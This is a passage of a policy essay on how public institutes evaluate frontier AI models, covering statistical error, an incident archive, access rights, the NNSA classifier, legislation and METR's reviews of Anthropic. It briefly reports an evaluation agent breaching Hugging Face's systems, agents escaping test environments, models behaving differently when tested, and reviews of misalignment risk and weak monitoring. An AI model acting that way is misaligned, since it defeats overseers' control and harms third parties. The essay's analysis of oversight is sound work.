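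The sampling error in a score depends on what the score is supposed to represent. NIST's AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation announced in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test might have included. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. One model can therefore score significantly higher than another on a benchmark without enough evidence that it is better in general.

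A capability threshold normally concerns the broader ability, so the evaluator needs generalized accuracy. The 6.5-point figure is right for generalized accuracy only if the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were 20 groups of ten near-copies, and the model passed or failed each group as a whole, the test would contain only 20 independent pieces of evidence. The sampling error would then be about 20 points, which is more than the margin.

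NIST recommends considering a method common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that each AI model has an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and that the probability *p* of a correct answer follows this rule:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of success. The evaluator estimates all abilities and difficulties together, which often gives a more precise result than averaging scores. This method needs more assumptions than averaging does, but the evaluator can check some of them against the data.

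NIST tried it on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. Human-written difficulty labels for one set of science questions poorly predicted how difficult the questions were for the models. On two other sets of questions, a group of models averaged about 83 percent, but their results varied in different ways. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent when a question was repeated. An evaluator would therefore learn more by adding new questions to the table set, and by repeating the existing questions in the fallacy set.

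These methods measure random error well, and unusual difficulty estimates can point to faulty questions. But they cannot estimate how much ability poor elicitation missed, no matter how many questions the evaluator adds. The 10-point allowance in the example still has to come from experiments with larger computing budgets and better tools, or from expert judgment.

### The missing archive

People chose the 50 percent threshold in the example, whereas physics determines the thresholds in a weapon. A model can cross the 50 percent threshold without any abrupt change. Weapons scientists also had equations to work from, but nobody has equations that predict from a model's weights whether it can carry out a new task. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

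A more serious problem is the lack of an archive like that of the nuclear tests. An AI institute has no large disasters to compare with models' earlier scores, so the 50 percent threshold is an informed guess.

Evaluators could still build an archive from smaller events. They can run trials in stages, from written questions to simulated tasks to supervised work with people, and see how well each stage predicts the next. Sandia's hierarchy of experiments is similar. Institutes can also collect reports of accidents and misuse, and monitor models after release.

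Some of this material already exists. Taylor describes an incident in summer 2026 in which a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a cyber evaluation and got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the breach five days before OpenAI linked it to the evaluation. Records like this show what a model did against a real company's defenders. The delay also shows that developers may be slow to recognize their own incidents, so an archive built only from their reports would have gaps.

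The official effort is at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 400 people that May and lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents among the areas for future work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to describe what makes monitoring after release hard. Epoch AI has published data on whether advances in models' cyber abilities are affecting people's lives, Stewart reports, which is the kind of comparison that validation needs.

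Such an archive would still have weaknesses. Most of its incidents would be minor, and using them to draw conclusions about a disaster would take judgment. The weapons archive had a milder form of the same problem, since the laboratories had rarely tested a weapon close to failure. A year with few recorded incidents might mean that models were harmless, that safeguards worked, that nobody had tried to misuse the models, or that incidents had gone unnoticed. Old records would also become less relevant as models changed.

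Evaluators could get more from a small archive by making predictions in advance, as the Sandia researchers recommended for simulations. The biology trial shows how useful this can be, since forecasters expected 27 percent of the people with AI to finish the central tasks, five times the actual figure, and also overestimated the group without it. If an institute published forecasts with every evaluation, such as how many real attacks of a certain type would follow a model's release, it would learn within a few years how far to trust its scores. This would work for common, moderate harms, but the institute would still have to rely on indirect evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened.

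### A maturity scale for AI evaluations

Sandia's maturity model graded how carefully a team had produced a simulation, and an AI institute could grade its evaluations similarly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends among other things that evaluators define the ability they want to measure, choose representative tasks, prepare for leaks and analyze errors. The scale below draws on that advice and on the faults described above. It is only an illustration that no institute has adopted.

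| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and marking | No checks | Success has a definite, checkable sign | Experts audit every task | Outsiders audit too, with a second score on the clean tasks |
| Leaks | Tasks based on public material | The same, with checks for leaks | Private tasks | New private tasks in every round |
| Elicitation | Default settings | Safeguards do not block the test | Larger budgets until the score levels off | A separate team also tries to raise the score |
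| Link to real use | None | Realistic simulation with stated limits | Trials with people or defended targets | Advance predictions that later evidence supports |
| Uncertainty | A score alone | Number of tasks and attempts | Sampling error for the wider class of tasks | Margin to a threshold, with all known errors |

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026 would get mostly 1s. It gets a 1 for tasks and marking because an attack either gains control of the target or does not. It gets a 0 for leaks because ExploitBench uses software flaws that were already known, and the model's training data could have included descriptions of them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the test, but the institutes published within a week of the model's release, which left little time for deeper elicitation, so a 1 seems fair there. The assessment gets a 1 for its link to real use because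 the institutes stated that the simulated company network had no active defenders. They also reported the number of attempts, which is enough for a 1 on uncertainty. Unpublished checks by the institutes could raise any of these grades.

One success in ten attempts is enough to show that Kimi K3 can take over the simulated network, so low grades do not make the assessment's main conclusion wrong. The success rate is much less certain, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

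The institutes found that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage on any of the 41 browser flaws, but this negative finding needs stronger support. If each flaw counts as one independent trial, the true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 7 percent with the same tools and computing budget, and it could be higher with a larger budget. An official should ask for at least a level 2 on elicitation before relying on this finding to decide, for instance, that browser makers have no urgent need to prepare.

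## Getting access to company models

The weapons laboratories bought computers from companies and used them to evaluate weapons the laboratories had designed themselves. A late or faulty machine slowed the work, but no supplier could keep a laboratory from examining a weapon. An AI institute, by contrast, has to evaluate models that companies make. Unless a model's weights are public, the company decides which version the institute sees, for how long, and whether anyone will answer the institute's questions.

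### Levels of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer's account to a conversation with the engineers who trained the model.

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can get the model to do | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| Early access to the finished model | The same, while the developer can still fix faults or delay release | The same abilities |
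| A version without safeguards | How capable the model is when it does not refuse | How well the safeguards work |
| Weights | What retraining can bring out, and some of the internal causes of the model's behavior | What happened during training |
| Training records | Whether test tasks leaked into the training data, and how abilities developed | Anything the developer did not record |
| Staff | Failed experiments, odd behavior and private doubts | Whatever the staff do not know or will not say |

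Suppose a model's safeguards make it refuse eight out of ten hacking tasks, and it completes half of the tasks it attempts. It scores 10 percent through the public interface but might score 50 percent without the safeguards. The higher figure matters if attackers find a way around the safeguards or steal the weights. An evaluator still needs the finished version to measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards.

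An evaluator with a model's weights can retrain the model and study its internal calculations, but keeping another copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. A developer can reduce this risk by letting evaluators work with the weights on its own premises, although the developer can then watch what they do.

Evaluators could use training records to answer questions that they cannot answer by testing. With Kimi K3's training data, for example, they could have checked whether the model had been trained on descriptions of the browser flaws in the joint test.

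Staff are the most useful source for knowledge that nobody has written down. The weapons laboratories' red teams can interview employees freely, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a comparable right at an AI company.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. When an institute tests a model through the developer's interface, its tasks pass through the developer's computers, so the developer could learn what the test contains. That is a nuisance for a hacking benchmark but would be unacceptable for a test of nuclear weapons knowledge, because a question precise enough to test what a model knows about bomb design might reveal a secret.

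### NNSA's tests of Claude

In April 2024, staff at the NNSA, the agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They tried to make the model give information that would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The tests took place in a top-secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The pilot program was due to run until February 2025 and later tested a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

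A weapons agency examined the models closely, but Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found, because the subject is sensitive.

After a year of testing, the two sides began to build a safeguard together. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter does. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes sharing information as harder than the technical work, because NNSA could not hand over classified material and the company had to protect its users' conversations. They solved the problem in four steps:

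- NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification low enough to share.
- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
- Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
- NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the cycle.

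In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since all its errors were missed worrying prompts, the 5.2 percent of worrying prompts it missed made up 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been worrying. CDO Magazine puts the total at 300 prompts, which implies roughly 220 worrying ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and 80 harmless ones.

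Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier whose actual false-alarm rate was almost 4 percent would have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 80. Even a much lower rate matters, because nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such conversations are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it would also flag 999 harmless ones, so only 9 percent of its flags would be right.

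The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than its results on artificial prompts, but testers may ask different questions from someone trying to hide a weapons program.

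The test also had a weakness, because NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and the prompts used to test it. A high score therefore shows that Anthropic applied the guidance well, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch dangerous requests NNSA had not thought of. Weapons scientists face a similar problem when they tune their simulations on old data.

Still, the arrangement let NNSA apply knowledge that no company could have to an Anthropic model that the agency could not have built. Anthropic offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But the work depended on good relations between the government and one company, and those relations broke down in 2026.

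### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude and sought assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human involvement. Most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon had six months to remove the technology from its systems, PBS reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

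The order extended to the weapons laboratories. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), and FedScoop listed the Energy Department's laboratories among the organizations that might have to remove it. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". NNSA does not appear to have announced the result of the review, or whether it stopped, continued or later resumed its tests of Claude.

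The Commerce Department kept its testing agreement with Anthropic and renegotiated it that spring. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies adopt new Anthropic models despite the supply-chain designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reported that in June parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Pentagon expected to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

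An order against using a company's model can easily stop the government from testing it too, because evaluators have to use the model to test it. Yet a government that distrusts a company has more reason to examine its models. The Commerce Department's agreement shows that officials can treat buying and testing separately, although nothing required them to do so.

The ASCI laboratories were better protected against losing access than evaluators of company models are. ASCI Red stayed at Sandia after Intel stopped making supercomputers, whereas evaluators lose access to a model that runs on its developer's computers as soon as either side ends the arrangement.

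### The voluntary agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, along with a similar one with OpenAI. Wccftech reported that the main term allowed the institute to examine each company's important new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, as the institute was then called, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards,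 that experts from other agencies could take part, and that the agreements allowed tests in classified facilities.

This is considerable access for an office with no power to demand it. It covers the first three levels in the table, and the work in classified facilities may sometimes have gone further. But the terms changed with the administration, and a company can decline to share a particular model.

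Anthropic did so in Britain later in 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI until after release, although the institute had tested its earlier models. The decision caused concern in the British government, but in public the Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies. A public evaluator that hopes to test a company's future models has good reason not to complain when the company withholds one.

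### Executive Order 14409

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, so the agency both sets the standard and judges models against it.

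The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. The order says it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

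The 30 days are a maximum. They would be enough for the kind of examination UK AISI described in 2024, but not for an uplift trial like the summer-long one with beginners in a biology laboratory. The order does not specify whether "access" includes the weights or a version without safeguards, and it lets companies set conditions on how the government uses the model.

The threshold concerns only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The order assigns tasks to the Treasury, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and others, and gives NIST a consulting role, but it does not mention the Department of Energy, which leads the testing for nuclear risk. In 2024 President Biden had asked the department, among other agencies, to test AI in classified settings. Leaving the department out makes sense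 for hacking, which the NSA knows better, but the department's experience with classified testing could have helped the agencies that had to design the new process.

The leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could limit UK AISI's access.

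### Voluntary access under pressure

Events in June made the framework look less voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department cited national security in imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By July 1 the department had agreed to lift the controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

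OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". The government approved a general release on July 8.

Critics on the left and right described this as licensing. Conner had already made the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner argued that no single step amounts to a license, but that after the export controls every developer had to expect punishment for refusing a request. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), after predicting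 in early June that the order would lead to involuntary approval.

The evidence for this reading is good, though partly circumstantial. OpenAI said publicly that it limited its release because the government asked, but the claim that it feared the same treatment as Anthropic is an inference. The companies' agreement to the August framework might also reflect real concern about their models' hacking abilities.

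Export controls are also a poor way to obtain access. They can take a model off the market, but they do not entitle an evaluator to see its weights, read the training records or question the staff. A company may offer this access to get the controls lifted, but the extent of the access would then depend on bargaining. A written right of access would let the evaluator ask for what is necessary for the test.

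### Bills in Congress and European law

The most direct proposal for a right of access to company models is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would give that right to the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories. The department would have to set up an evaluation program within 90 days, covering any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights, along with detailed information about its design and training.

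The bill defines a developer as anyone who has begun to prepare a training run, so the department could ask for material long before release. No one could release a model, including an open-weight one, without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill requires developers only to participate. The department's report would have no legal effect on whether a model could be released, so a company that cooperated fully could still release one that had done badly on every test.

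The bill has two weaknesses. It contains no rules on how the department must protect the weights and trade secrets it collects, whereas Executive Order 14409 requires protection against theft and disclosure. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also exclude dangerous models trained with less computing, and changing the definition would require a vote of Congress. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on September 29, 2025, the day the sponsors introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since.

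A different bill would give CAISI a permanent place in law but no right of access to company models. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell introduced in February 2026 with two colleagues, would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center. But the center could assess AI systems only with public information or information that companies volunteered, so it would still have to ask for every model.

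Three newer proposals would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison published by Transformer (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. This arrangement is the closest of the three to that of the weapons laboratories, where reviewers can talk to the people who did the work. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

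The European Union already has legal powers to compel access to companies' models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the act, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The access provision does not mention weights, so a developer might dispute a demand for them. Under the law as adopted, the Commission could enforce these powers from August 2, 2026.

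A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. At the minimum rate in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, a company would have to refuse for about four years to owe that much.

| Route | Access it provides | Pressure to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
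|---|---|---|---|
| US company agreements | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | None in law | In use |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered models for up to 30 days | None in the order | In use, framework unpublished |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Code, training data, weights and training details | No release, and at least $1 million a day | In committee |
| Young–Cantwell bill | Public or volunteered information | None | Introduced |
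| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations | Government could block a dangerous model | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations | No release without approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies | Government could block a dangerous model | Discussion draft |
| EU AI Act | Interface, other technical means and source code | Fine of up to 3 percent of revenue | In force |

### The case for voluntary access

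The strongest evidence for the voluntary approach is that companies have already supplied unreleased models, removed safeguards and helped NNSA build a classifier without any legal duty to do so. Weapons scientists likewise got much of what they needed from IBM because its engineers wanted the project to succeed. A law can force a company to hand over documents, but it can much less easily force an engineer to mention an odd result nobody asked about. Companies that fear a penalty may also have lawyers check every answer.

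Opponents of compulsion also worry about what a government would do with the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, perhaps reasonable safety measures at first and later influence over what models are allowed to say. The treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives this concern some basis. The government imposed export controls on the company's models while fighting it over a military contract, and has not published the rules it applies to any company.

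A third objection, made by RANE, is that restricting the release and export of American models could slow innovation and benefit Chinese rivals. But the delays in June and July lasted only 12 days for GPT-5.6 and less than three weeks for Anthropic's models. In the joint test that July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest American models at hacking. A few weeks of testing would not have closed that gap, though a slow approval process for every release might eventually do so.

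### The case for compulsion

Evaluators most need access to a model when it may do badly, but under a voluntary system a company that suspects this can refuse the test, release the model before testing or supply a weaker version. Nobody has shown that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI because it expected a poor result, but the institute could not have required access in any case. Cooperation can also put a company at a disadvantage, because one that gives the government 30 days with its model may lose 30 days to a competitor that does not. A law would impose the same delay on both.

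The argument has grown stronger since AI agents escaped from their test environments in several cases. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which researches law and AI, said afterwards that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and a better view of how companies use models internally. The last of these matters because evaluators given access before release learn nothing about a model that the developer is already using on its own systems. Senator Mark Warner has argued for mandatory evaluation before release (The Next Web, 2026). A voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September relies instead on internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

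Conner argues that fear of government power is a reason to legislate. If the executive can already stop a release, Congress should specify when it may do so. Conner proposes that any restriction be temporary, and that the government disclose it and let the company challenge it in court. A statute with these limits would protect companies better than a secret framework does.

Most objections to compelling companies to give access concern the power to block a model's release, which an evaluator does not need. Congress could give the evaluator a right to inspect and leave decisions about release to someone else, or to a later law. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill nearly does this, but it would require companies to provide everything at once. A narrower law could guarantee evaluators a version of the model without safeguards and enough time for each test. Weights and training records could stay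 on the company's premises, and evaluators could examine them there if they could say what they expected to learn. Employees who answered questions candidly would need protection like that given to the directors of the weapons laboratories when they advise the president.

The law should bind the government too. It could require public evaluators to keep testing a company's models during a contract dispute like the one in February 2026. It would also have to provide funding. CAISSI's current allocation pays for about 22 people, too few to make much use of a right to inspect the weights and training data of every large developer.

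## Arranging independent review and publication

A right to inspect models would give a public evaluator evidence, but someone also has to check the evaluator. At the weapons laboratories, secrecy ruled out the usual method, in which scientists publish their work and outsiders criticize it. The government instead showed secret material to several groups of reviewers, including a rival laboratory, academic advisers, congressional auditors and committees of the National Academies.

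### A rival laboratory

The government founded Lawrence Livermore in 1952, after Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and other physicists argued that Los Alamos was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb and needed a competitor. Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, produced much smaller explosions than its designers expected, but within a few years it was designing the warhead for the Navy's first submarine-launched missile. From then on, each laboratory had people who knew enough to find faults in the other's designs and might win work by doing so.

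The rivalry weakened after 1992, when there were few new designs to compete over, but the laboratories still examine each other's weapons. The red teams that challenge the annual assessments include experts from the other laboratories. Each red team reports to the director of the laboratory it is challenging, who must by law pass on a summary of its findings. Having two laboratories also exposed errors that one might have missed, such as the systematic difference in how they inferred a weapon's yield from chemical traces. No other laboratory does the same work as Sandia, so Sandia has to look harder for qualified reviewers.

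A National Academies committee studied these arrangements in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). It found peer review of nuclear designs healthy but worried that designers had too little practice in turning a new idea into hardware. It recommended a series of competitions in which the laboratories would design and build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. Designers also review the other laboratory's weapons, so this practice should make them better reviewers too.

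### Advisers, auditors and committees

Most members of JASON, the group that reviewed QMU in 2005, are university scientists with security clearances. The group elects its own members and spends part of each summer on studies for government agencies. In August 1995, a JASON panel that included veteran weapons designers concluded that the United States could keep high confidence in its weapons without nuclear tests. Clinton endorsed the test ban the same month.

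JASON's conclusions did not always support the program's plans. In 2006, it reviewed the laboratories' research on aging plutonium and found that the plutonium in most types of weapon would last at least 100 years. That finding weakened one argument for the replacement warhead that NNSA was promoting. In 2009, JASON reported that the laboratories could extend the lives of the existing weapons for decades. The laboratory directors disputed parts of the study in letters that became public. Because JASON had published an unclassified summary, outsiders could follow the dispute even though the technical details remained secret.

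But JASON depends on the agencies it advises for its questions, information and money. When the Defense Department ended its contract with the group in 2019, NNSA, whose work JASON reviewed, helped it survive by giving it a new contract.

GAO answers to Congress and publishes many of its reports. Its auditors were good at finding late projects and vague milestones, but it wasn't their job to judge whether a physics model was right. The National Academies committee that examined QMU could do that, but some of its members had already worked on JASON's review. Few people outside the laboratories knew enough to serve, so the same experts were used repeatedly.

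All these groups reviewed laboratories that were assessing their own weapon designs. A director could give the president an unwelcome opinion without fear of punishment, but no separate organization had the staff and computers to produce its own full assessment. The weapons program is therefore a better guide to building expertise than to keeping it independent. The AI institutes, by contrast, have no models of their own to defend, but they know much less about each model than the company that made it.

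### Tests by two governments

For an AI institute, the nearest equivalent of a rival laboratory is another country's institute. NIST reports that in late 2024 its center and the British institute jointly tested a model before its release. The two also assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but the check was quick, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. NIST notes that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

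The institutes published a single set of results, so readers cannot tell whether British and American staff would have reached the same scores separately. Los Alamos and Livermore discovered their disagreement about yields because each had its own method. A joint evaluation could include a similar check with little extra work. Each institute could run five of the ten attempts on the simulated company network, using its own tools and instructions, and they could publish both averages. With so few attempts, only a large gap would be meaningful, but it would show that the score depended heavily on who ran the test.

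Two reports on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, come closer to this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability about the same as that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI reached the same conclusion from its own narrow hacking tasks. The institutes work closely together and may make some of the same mistakes, but agreement between two separate reports is better evidence than one joint score.

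In February 2026, members of the wider network of national AI institutes agreed on principles for making evaluations reproducible and transparent, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The members left open what information evaluators should share. UK AISI reported that the network met again in Seoul that July to work on best practice.

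### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A private reviewer can sometimes see more than a government institute can. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

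METR has been willing to publish criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

METR's review of October 20, 2026 dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Others concern how Anthropic trained the models and how likely the company is to stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

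Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after the company read it.

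Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still judged the risk to be low, but weaker monitoring makes that judgment less likely to hold for later models. Good monitoring might still catch a more capable model, whereas a model's limited ability offers no protection once the company trains a stronger one. Someone who had read only the public report could have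 reached the same verdict and still been too optimistic about the next model.

### More access and more redactions

On November 5, METR published two further reviews, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For these, it had seen much more of the company's private data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

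For the other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

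The public can miss useful information because of a small difference in wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

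The October reviewers had seen one document, and nothing was redacted. By November, METR had seen much more, and much more of its evidence was therefore confidential. The weapons program partly solved this problem by letting JASON put secret details in a classified report for officials and members of Congress and publish a summary for everyone else. METR could similarly give a full version of its reviews to UK AISI or CAISI, if Anthropic agreed and the institute promised to protect it. Government experts could then check whether the public conclusions followed from the confidential evidence.

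Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with people from those companies. Gyges writes that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

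Gyges was responding to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, as regulators do at some banks. Anthropic announced on October 15 that, as a first step, it had begun to give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

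METR's criticism of Anthropic in May suggests that social ties have not silenced it. The weapons program's reviewers also had close ties to the laboratories, because expertise was scarce. The greater weakness is that METR's six staff are at Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw after a bad report. A bank cannot remove its supervisors in this way because the law requires their presence.

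### Who should choose the assessors

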